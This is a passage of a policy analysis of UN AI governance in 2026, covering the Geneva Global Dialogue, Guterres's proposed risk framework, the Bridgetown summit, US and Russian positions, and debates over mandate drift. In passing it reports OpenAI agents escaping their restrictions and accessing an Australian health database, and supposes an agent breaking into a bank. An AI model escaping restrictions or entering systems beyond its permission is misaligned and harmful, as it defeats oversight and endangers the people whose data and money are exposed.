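The most important merger put open models under the theme of access. Governments discussed open models in the session on divides, and discussed safety in a separate session the next day, so neither session was designed to deal with the conflict between openness and safety. The sessions on the first two themes also ran at the same time, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between them.

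The Dialogue cannot work on military AI, which is outside its remit, but nobody stopped speakers from raising it. Secretary-General Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, then called for a ban on "killer robots". The prime minister of Luxembourg wanted human judgment to remain part of every life-and-death decision.

### Which goals the statements joined

The table compares ten statements. Those of the Group of 77 and the European Union come from their published texts, both titled *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The other eight are speeches taken from the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, which are machine-made transcripts and not official records.

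A "yes" for frontier risk means the speaker mentioned dangers from the most advanced systems or from AI outside human control. A "yes" for the SDGs means the speaker named them; a general mention of development was not enough, since nearly everyone made one. Mentions of data centres do not count as mentions of data. The last column gives the strongest link in each statement.

| Speaker | Frontier or catastrophic risk | SDGs | Data | Human rights | Strongest link between goals |
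|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | No | Yes | Yes | No | Condition: benefits need finance, technology and skills |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Condition: people adopt AI only if they trust it |
| United States | No | No | No | No | Purpose: accountability helps adoption |
| China | No | No | No | No | Listed together: development and safety |
| Botswana | No | Yes | No | Yes | Listed together: development and rights |
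| Eswatini | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Condition: innovation needs trust |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Yes | Purpose: finance helps institutions use AI safely |
| Lesotho | No | No | Yes | Yes | Condition: regulation needs skills and institutions |
| Maldives | No | No | Yes | No | Condition: fair benefits need good data and accountability |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | No | Condition: people use AI only if they trust it |

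Only two of the ten governments in the sample mentioned frontier or catastrophic risk. One was Eswatini, whose prime minister said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". Outside the sample, Georgia's president spoke of preventing "existential risks", and Spain's minister listed biological risks among growing dangers. Guterres was more specific than most governments, asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods of testing them.

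This is a weak response to a panel that had just told the same audience there were no technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions. But three minutes is very little time, and many ministers had probably prepared their speeches before they could read the report.

Six of the ten statements contain a condition, more than one would expect from the UN's own texts. But these conditions are claims about cause and effect, and no speaker in the sample proposed that a country or company should lose a benefit for neglecting a duty.

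The conditions also fell into two groups. The European Union and Singapore put trust first. The EU said there will be "no innovation in AI without adoption, and no adoption without trust", so safeguards have to come early. The Group of 77 and Lesotho put capacity first, since a government without trained staff cannot test or regulate AI. Indonesia, which is outside the sample, put this most bluntly as "capacity before compliance".

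Indonesia's order, capacity before duties, is reasonable up to a point. Malawi's minister complained that his country lacked the scale of richer ones but had to meet the same high standards, and so had to choose between unacceptable risks and being left behind. But Indonesia's order sets no date for accepting duties, so a government could always say that it needed more capacity first.

A bargain could reconcile the two positions if countries received help and took on safety duties at the same time, as they do for nuclear energy, but no one in the sample offered one. Pakistan's minister came closer to the opposite view, telling delegates that "the whole purpose of governance is to enable development".

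Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental group that campaigns on AI risk, made the clearest argument for joining the two goals. He said that closing the AI divide and governing AI's risks were one agenda, because countries with no influence over the most advanced systems are exposed to their dangers just like everyone else.

### Human rights and the Group of 77

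*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, looks for common ground in the written statements. The post, on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that the statements of the Group of 77, Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building do not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom. But the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concludes that a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions".

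They are right about the bloc's text, but the bloc's members are also divided. All four African states in the table belong to the Group of 77 and mentioned human, fundamental or people's rights. Lesotho did so after formally supporting the bloc's statement. India and Indonesia, two of the bloc's largest members, also spoke in favour of human rights. Uruguay's representative delivered the bloc's statement, which did not mention human rights, but Uruguay's own statement relied on them.

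A text written for 134 countries usually contains only what all of them can accept, so the omission suggests that some members objected or that nobody insisted. It does not show that most members are indifferent. Japan's silence is also a reason for caution, because Japan has joined the main UN human rights treaties and presumably did not mean to reject them in a short speech about AI.

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that Switzerland chaired in 2026, wanted the Dialogue grounded in human rights law and warned about unlawful surveillance and censorship, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. Governments agreed most easily on a narrower subject, protecting children, which speakers from Indonesia, Spain, France, Iraq and the United States all mentioned. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under its first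 rule, companies would not release a system that children can use unless it had undergone safety tests designed for children and was subject to independent oversight. This would make market access depend on a safety duty, but companies would be free not to sign the pledge.

### Access to AI as the likeliest source of commitments

Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns argue that neither human rights nor general principles of governance will provide the common understanding the Dialogue needs. They see more promise in universal access to AI technology, combined with governments' ability to set conditions on that access. This idea recurred in the statements, fits the UN's work on development, and "could actually deliver some commitments".

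All ten speakers in the table wanted more countries to have access to AI or to share in its benefits. The gap in AI use is large. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the meeting that 27 per cent of working-age people in the global North used AI, compared with 15 per cent in the global South.

The speakers meant different things by access, though:

- The Group of 77 asked for technology transfer, finance and fair access to data and infrastructure.
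- Kenya wanted affordable computing power and data sets that represent African languages.
- China offered open-source models and training.
- The United States hoped to spread "the full AI stack", from chips to applications, across partner countries through bilateral diplomacy.

The last two offers compete with each other. In *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the ambassador defines digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* places the Dialogue in the same rivalry. A poor country might benefit from two suppliers competing for its business, but it would not necessarily gain any say over the products.

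Access can also deepen dependence. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, warns that these countries could come to rely on foreign systems trained on their own national data. This concern may explain why data featured in six of the ten statements. The Group of 77 proposed exploring "Data for Development", which would treat data as a strategic resource and help countries to govern it. The proposal links data to development but leaves out the use of data to make AI safer.

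There is less evidence of commitments. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public money for AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global fund, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea. The European Union, the United States and China offered no sum in their plenary statements.

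The capacity network that the Advisory Body had recommended made more progress, and more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for it. UN agencies also launched an expanded online catalogue of their AI work. It listed 623 capacity-building projects, only 87 of which involved more than one agency. Commitments like these require little of governments and leave them free to withdraw.

Governments therefore look most likely to agree on access, as long as they do not have to say who will pay. Access is also the easiest place to add safety requirements, because whoever provides computing power or a model can ask for something in return. A shared computing centre could require its users to test their models for dangerous abilities. The conditions mentioned by the three scholars could include such a requirement, but the developing countries in the sample asked for access without safety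 duties attached, and the suppliers did not propose any.

### What the summary sends to New York

The co-chairs published their summary some time after the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
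2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The first area sets a mild condition, since a government can weigh risks without reducing them. The third gives human rights more prominence than the Group of 77's statement did. None of the four areas is devoted to safe AI, although it was the first subject in the resolution and one of the four themes in Geneva. The areas also don't mention frontier systems or loss of control.

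The list also omitted a practical proposal on safety. Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, said that incident reporting, shared evaluation methods and joint test environments could help countries learn from failures and prevent repeated harm. Cambodia separately asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents. Governments had left incident sharing out of the Dialogue's remit in 2025, and the list would have been a chance to bring it back.

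The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the SDGs. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. They must seek the "common understandings" that the resolution requires. They can draw on the summary, but they do not have to start from the four areas. If they do, the discussion will begin with an emphasis on development and capacity, and a government that wants to discuss uncontrollable AI will have to add the topic.

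The timetable is tight. The panel's next annual report is due the same month, so delegates may again have only days to read it.

### Whether a forum without decisions is worth having

The best argument for the Dialogue is that governments speak more freely when they are not negotiating. Uruguay could defend human rights and Eswatini could raise human control without first persuading the 133 other countries in their bloc. It helps negotiators to know, before they draft anything, that some members will raise subjects the bloc leaves out. The United States had called the Scientific Panel an overreach in February but still sent a speaker to the Dialogue in July. It would probably have stayed away from talks on binding rules.

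Governments can also use a forum to share practices that need no agreement. The Netherlands described its public register of about 1,500 algorithms used by government bodies and offered it as an example others could adapt. The Dialogue may have been the first chance for the many countries outside the main AI summits to question such a scheme or describe their own problems.

Critics can reply that little of this required a dialogue. Ayalew and colleagues remark that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues", and a series of three-minute speeches with automatic cut-offs comes close to being a set of monologues. The thematic sessions allowed more exchange, but a co-chair of the session on human rights named two invited participants, one of them an AI worker, who had missed the meeting because they could not get visas.

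Several governments wanted the Dialogue to lead to more than discussion. Austria's state secretary said that good intentions do not stop harm, but "Rules do". Algeria's minister considered principles insufficient without mechanisms and measurable progress. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although the resolution gives it no decisions to make.

The most serious problem for anyone worried about catastrophe is the Dialogue's slow pace. Tallinn pointed out that it meets once a year, while AI now changes every few months. The incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions had begun in May, two months before the meeting, and the Dialogue had no procedure requiring anyone to tell the delegates about it.

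On balance, the Dialogue is more useful for development than for safety. A country can copy a register or join a training network without waiting for others to act, so an exchange of ideas is often enough. Restraint in building dangerous systems depends on verification, which speeches cannot provide. The Dialogue could still help governments that want binding rules find one another, though they would have to negotiate any treaty elsewhere. Austria called for a binding framework, Luxembourg was ready for binding rules where voluntary ones fall short, and Bahrain was exploring a study for a global treaty initiative on AI's risks.

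## New calls for oversight and objections to a wider United Nations role, autumn 2026

At the General Assembly's yearly debate on 22 September 2026, eleven weeks after the first Global Dialogue, Secretary-General Guterres called for work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He repeated the call in Barbados on 23 November, about five weeks before he was due to leave office, and gave governments a year to develop the framework.

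Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Governments agreed much less about how to respond to AI than about its importance.

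### What the framework would cover

Guterres listed six parts of the framework when he spoke to reporters in Barbados, in an account that allAfrica (2026) republished from the UN's news service:

- safety measures that all countries share;
- compatible methods of testing AI systems;
- standards and safeguards with a clear meaning;
- minimum rules on transparency;
- evaluation and oversight of advanced models by independent bodies;
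- help for every country in applying the rest.

Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This goes further than the Advisory Body's plan for incident sharing, which governments dropped in 2025, because that plan covered only incidents that had strained state agencies, and a near miss may not have done so.

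The subject is narrower than the Dialogue's. Five of the six parts are about safety, and the sixth, capacity-building, would support them, whereas in the Dialogue's terms safe AI serves development. But its limits are unclear. Guterres tied independent evaluation to "advanced" models without defining the term, and "risk" could mean anything from an engineered pandemic to a biased hiring tool.

The powers are even less clear. The six parts do not include a penalty or identify an overseer, which could be a committee that reads companies' test results or a group of inspectors with a right to enter a data centre. Guterres's immediate request to governments was to "begin discussions". The table compares his proposal with the agency that the Advisory Body described in 2024 but did not recommend.

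| Job | Possible agency (2024) | Proposed framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The agency develops them | Governments agree on shared measures and standards |
| Dangerous systems | The agency monitors them | Independent evaluation of advanced models, with common approaches to testing |
| Serious incidents | The agency receives and investigates reports | More openness about incidents and near misses |
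| Compliance | The agency verifies it | Independent oversight, by a body yet to be chosen |
| Emergencies | The agency coordinates the response | Not among the six parts |
| Help for countries | The agency promotes peaceful uses | Support in applying the safeguards |

Governments could adopt a framework through a non-binding General Assembly resolution, without needing a headquarters. They could conceivably do so within a year, since they negotiated Resolution 79/325 in about seven months. However, the Advisory Body had allowed up to two years for harmonising such rules, and that did not include independent oversight. The next Secretary-General will also have to decide whether to press for a predecessor's idea.

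Guterres said that no single model for handling AI risk suits all countries, but asked for comparable evaluations and common terms, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (新华网, 2026). This aim is modest but useful, because if a laboratory in Nairobi and one in London test the same model by different methods, neither can tell whether the other has found a new danger or just used a different scale.

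### Safety and computing power in Barbados

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the summit in the capital, Bridgetown, for more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. It aimed to close the gap between growing risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

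It produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The part reported by Xinhua calls for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI.

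These requests cover both safety and access but don't make either conditional on the other. The regional pools would be a practical place to connect them. Whoever runs a pool controls the hardware and decides who may use it, so the operator could require safety tests and cut off users who skipped them. The reported proposal includes no such rule.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. She is right about the need for expertise, but her argument is a weaker case for access to chips. A government could own a large share of a regional pool of chips and still have nobody able to judge a model built in California. The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel had offered a closer link between safety and inclusion in a thematic brief on capacity-building.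 The brief describes the value of countries testing AI in their own languages to show where systems "fall short or are unsafe", though it recommends no policy.

Two national leaders at the summit proposed conditions for AI suppliers. Mottley agreed with an interviewer that a frontier laboratory should bear the cost when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed an emergency "kill switch" for the laboratory's models. She said the ability to stop using a product had "to be a condition of the sale". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

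Mottley and Macron suggested withholding a benefit from anyone who neglected safety, which no government had done in the sample of ten statements from Geneva four months earlier. Their bargaining power differs. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked the terms could choose not to sell there. The European Union, or a large group of small states acting together, would be harder to ignore.

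Participants drew different messages from the summit. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the main one was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits more evenly shared, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The minister, Lulu Ranne, also said that the summit had heeded a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in one speech that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South.

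### The Security Council's briefing on frontier risk

The Security Council had already taken up the most advanced AI systems on 23 September, when France used its Council presidency to hold a ministerial briefing chaired by its foreign minister. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

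France argued that frontier AI falls under the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. It said AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, where knowledge that helps a laboratory could also help an attacker.

Unlike the Global Dialogue, the Security Council has no general responsibility for AI in schools or for open data, and it is not bound by the non-military limit in Resolution 79/325. But it can act on frontier AI only if neither the United States nor China vetoes the action.

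The Center described the United States and China as answering France from opposite positions in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China had favoured the UN as the main channel for AI governance since the 2024 Compact talks.

France's position was mixed. Macron told the General Assembly that countries needed to be able to audit AI models without depending on "a handful of private actors". He also wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and said France intended to compete to build frontier systems. More competitors would reduce dependence on a few companies but would also give an overseer more developers to watch.

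The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center lists among the main developments of that period. According to Scientific Panel figures cited by Brookings, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. A deal between them could therefore cover most of the hardware used for the largest training runs without involving any UN body. However, it would not give a third country such as Australia a right to be told about an incident that affected its own database.

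### The American objection to "global governance"

American officials objected to UN authority over AI in several settings in 2026, though they kept attending the meetings.

- 2025: The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August, although Kratsios was already dismissing talk of existential risk.
- February 2026: The United States asked for a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's members, as the United Nations noted, and called the new bodies an overreach. Paraguay was the only other country to vote no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).
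- July 2026: Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva about adoption and economic growth.
- 22 September 2026: President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" the building of any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in".
- 23 September 2026: Kratsios gave the Security Council his warning about drift.

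The objection is mainly about who has authority. Trump also told the Assembly that the United States would watch the technology closely. In June he had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. In September he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The administration's interest in early access shows that it accepts that someone outside the company should know about new models, but it does not want the UN to have that role.

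There is a respectable argument against international oversight. Most of the leading developers are American, and American courts and voters can hold their own government to account for how it regulates them. They could not do the same with an international overseer, and some of the governments that would help choose it censor their own citizens. The argument's weakness is that people in other countries cannot vote in American elections, even though an AI agent built in California can enter their hospitals' computers.

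The objection also applies poorly to the existing bodies, because the Scientific Panel summarises research, the Dialogue hosts discussion, and neither can control anything. It applies better to Guterres's framework, because independent oversight of advanced models would mostly mean overseeing American companies.

On the separate matter of military AI, the United States and Russia both opposed two resolutions in 2025 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee approved the resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

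### China's separate organisation

China supports a strong UN role and is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries, fewer than a sixth of the UN's members, signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

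Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. That remit is closer to the Advisory Body's capacity network than to an agency with inspectors. At the same conference, China's planning ministry released a broader action plan on AI cooperation. It addresses safety under "security governance", one of eight areas that also include computing and open ecosystems.

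Governments are founding the organisation by an agreement among themselves, so it does not need the General Assembly to renew it or approve its budget, and it could outlast the Scientific Panel. The attraction for developing countries is probably practical, because a host with its own AI industry can supply models and training directly. But the host would also have great influence over what the members discuss, and a body based in Shanghai seems unlikely to review a Chinese company's safety tests frankly.

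The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It held a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Both powers are thus offering access to technology through groups they lead. A government that belongs to either group needs the UN less for access, though it may still want a say in the rules through the UN.

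### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia wrote the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The UN's press release lists 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave 42.

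The Russian draft resolution has 13 points and excludes military AI. Its stated aims are for governments to review the two bodies' first year and confirm support for them, according to the legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The draft affirms that the UN has a central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. It also calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty, the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and an end to digital divides.

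One clause requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Two years earlier, Russia had been among the states objecting to references to human rights in the Compact, so its diplomats had either softened their position or accepted the clause to win votes. In describing the text's priorities, Chumakov discussed development and the concentration of technology in a few companies and countries, but did not mention frontier systems or loss of control.

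The content closely resembles what the Group of 77 had asked for in Geneva, so supporters had good reasons to like it. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and in setting its rules. Chumakov described the supporters as states that want to build their digital future without being dictated to by certain countries and corporations.

The explanations that other governments gave are more varied.

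| Speaker | Position | Reason | Type of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches | Content |
| European Union | Objected | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process too early | Procedure |
| United Kingdom | Objected | The text did not have consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural | Procedure |
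| Mexico | Voted in favour | Governments should respect the two bodies' existing mandates | Scope |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue | Resources |

The main stated objection was therefore to procedure, although the United States objected to content. Chumakov said that during the talks other states had accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. He said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages. He thought some states' real objection was to the priority for developing countries.

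An earlier vote counts against his explanation. In November 2025, the same committee approved a resolution on information and communications technologies for sustainable development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Australia voted for that text but objected to Russia's a year later. Governments opposed to digital help for poor countries would probably not have supported the 2025 resolution. The comparison is imperfect, because a vice-chair of the committee introduced the 2025 text, whereas Russia's draft came from a single government with few Western allies. Some states may have voted against the draft because of its sponsor, though diplomats do not usually give that reason in public.

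The draft also divided developing countries. The Group of 77 has 134 members, and some of the 79 votes in favour came from states outside it, such as Russia and Mexico. More than 50 of the bloc's members therefore abstained, stayed away or voted no. Paraguay was among those that voted no, and Zambia, which had helped lead the talks on the Compact, abstained.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Adoption would increase political support for the development parts of the two mandates, but it would not bind governments or give either body new powers. It would also end the consensus under which the Compact and Resolution 79/325 were adopted.

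### Four routes from safety to wider control

Kratsios's word "drift" sums up an argument about how mandates grow, although he did not spell out the steps. In this argument, governments create a body to deal with a few grave dangers, and it takes on more subjects because every country has a different worry about AI. Eventually, even if no government planned it, rules that began with pathogens and runaway agents extend to what a chatbot may say, where a company must keep its data, and who may publish a model.

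The argument deserves attention because governments could also use safety measures as a means of control. Testing before release, access to a developer's records and the ability to shut a system down would all help in an emergency. Mottley's kill switch could stop an agent that was emptying a bank's accounts, but another government could use it in the week before an election to cut off a model that answered questions about corruption.

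Governments may revise the remits of both AI bodies, along with the rest of the Compact, when they review it in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Because the Compact's five objectives will all be under negotiation at once, a state could offer to support safety testing in return for stronger language on digital sovereignty, which some governments use to defend control over what their citizens read. The European Union has complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate digital process, probably this review. The complaint suggests that the bargaining has begun.

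The "common understandings" due from the second Dialogue in May 2027 offer a less restricted route to a wider United Nations role, because they concern "priority areas" for AI governance and Resolution 79/325 does not limit what those can be. Once governments have agreed on a phrase, anyone can quote it in a later, stronger text. This can happen quickly. In the dispute over Russia's draft, other states accused Russia of selectively quoting the Geneva summary, which was a few months old and had no legal force.

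**Uptake by UN agencies.** Resolution 79/325 tells agencies to consider the two bodies' work when they help individual countries. An agency that trains a new regulator can influence the law the regulator later writes, even if nobody in the Assembly has voted on it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, but UNESCO later added methods for assessing the impact of AI systems and how ready governments are to develop AI ethically. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes these additions. It was written for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which favours this kind of growth.

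The same article contains a better example of UN wording spreading. In 2021, the UN human rights office recommended an express ban on AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, which called on states to stop using such systems. The resemblance does not prove that one text caused the other, but within three years an idea from a UN office appeared in a resolution that passed without a vote. Whether that is alarming depends on the idea, and this one protects people from governments as well as companies.

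A new framework would be the shortest route, because it is the only one of the four that already includes a call for independent oversight. Its reach would depend on the meaning of "risk". The Elders, a group of former leaders, want the term "AI safety" broadened to include AI's social, political and economic impact, and they want the UN to play an essential role. If governments wrote that broader definition into the framework, the overseer's remit would cover most uses of AI.

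Any of these texts could gain practical force without becoming law, as the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations have. If the governments of large markets made compliance with a UN safety framework a condition of entry, as Macron suggested for the Paris Call, companies would have to follow it wherever they were based. This is the most plausible form of the argument because it does not assume that the UN will ever have inspectors. But those governments would be the ones enforcing the framework, and they could impose much the same conditions without the UN.

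### What the bodies lack

The obvious reply is that the present bodies are far too weak to do any of this. Negotiators removed powers and tasks at nearly every stage between the Advisory Body's report and Resolution 79/325. These included early warnings and incident sharing, which would have been useful for safety and hard to abuse. Any changes to the mandates since 2024 have mostly narrowed them.

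A lack of funding also supports the reply, since a forum that cannot pay for its delegates to attend is unlikely to supervise an industry. Zambia abstained because the poorest countries still had no secured funds to take part in a meeting less than six months away.

It is less clear whether the panel and the Dialogue are permanent. Participants in a July Brookings discussion pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit and that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting. On that reading, the Dialogue will end after the New York meeting unless governments renew it. But the resolution's review clause sets no expiry date, and UN mandates tend to continue unless someone ends them.

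The UN's work on AI can also expand without a new resolution. In July 2026 Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for capacity-building, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. Hickok and colleagues want the next Secretary-General to build on all four. These schemes are voluntary and a successor could drop them, so they are evidence that the UN's agenda is widening, but not that it has control. Nobody has yet shown that any of the UN's AI texts since 2023 forced a company or a government to do anything.

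The reply is therefore strong for the existing bodies but much weaker for a framework that nobody has written. A government that fears mandate drift has reason to care how that framework defines its terms, especially "risk", "advanced" and "oversight", but less reason to vote against a panel of 40 scientists who review published research.

### The worry that breadth crowds out catastrophe

People who worry most about catastrophic risk can object to broad mandates for the opposite reason. A UN body with a dozen subjects may never control any of them and may give too little time to the one that could kill millions of people.

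Governments' own priorities support this concern. Brookings reports that in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments also hold the votes at the UN. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence then left out frontier systems, and none of Guterres's four July initiatives was about loss of control. Even a summit named after AI safety called for investment in capacity.

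The Elders' proposal would make the problem worse. If "AI safety" includes jobs, disinformation and the economy, an official can report progress on safety even if no one has tested whether a model helps to make a pathogen. Those other harms are already affecting people, which is a good reason to work on them as issues separate from AI safety.

There is also evidence that a broad mandate can leave room for work on specific risks. The Scientific Panel used its very broad remit to publish a detailed brief on loss of control within three months of its first report, and the Security Council discussed the subject the same week. By November, the Secretary-General's proposed framework also included frontier risk. A similar effect is harder to see in the Dialogue, where delegates divide two days a year among seven subjects.

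There is more evidence for the worry that other topics will crowd catastrophic risk off the agenda than for the worry that the UN will gain wide control over AI. Crowding out would only require governments to keep preferring other topics, whereas they have repeatedly refused to grant the powers the UN would need for wide control.

A narrow framework could reduce both dangers. Governments could limit independent oversight to the most capable models and to a short list of abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or evading human control, and state that the framework gives no authority over what a model may say. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar limit in 2023 for the agency they proposed. But developing countries would have little reason to vote for a framework that offered them nothing else, so it would probably need to include access to computing power in exchange for their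 support. That would make the framework somewhat broader again.

Governments could also negotiate outside the United Nations. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the Group of 20 to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, though it would need the support of the United States and China. Both are members of the group, which makes bargaining simpler than among 193 states. But an American president who rejects a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations may also reject a smaller one. Barbados is not a member, so Mottley would again have to wait for others to decide.
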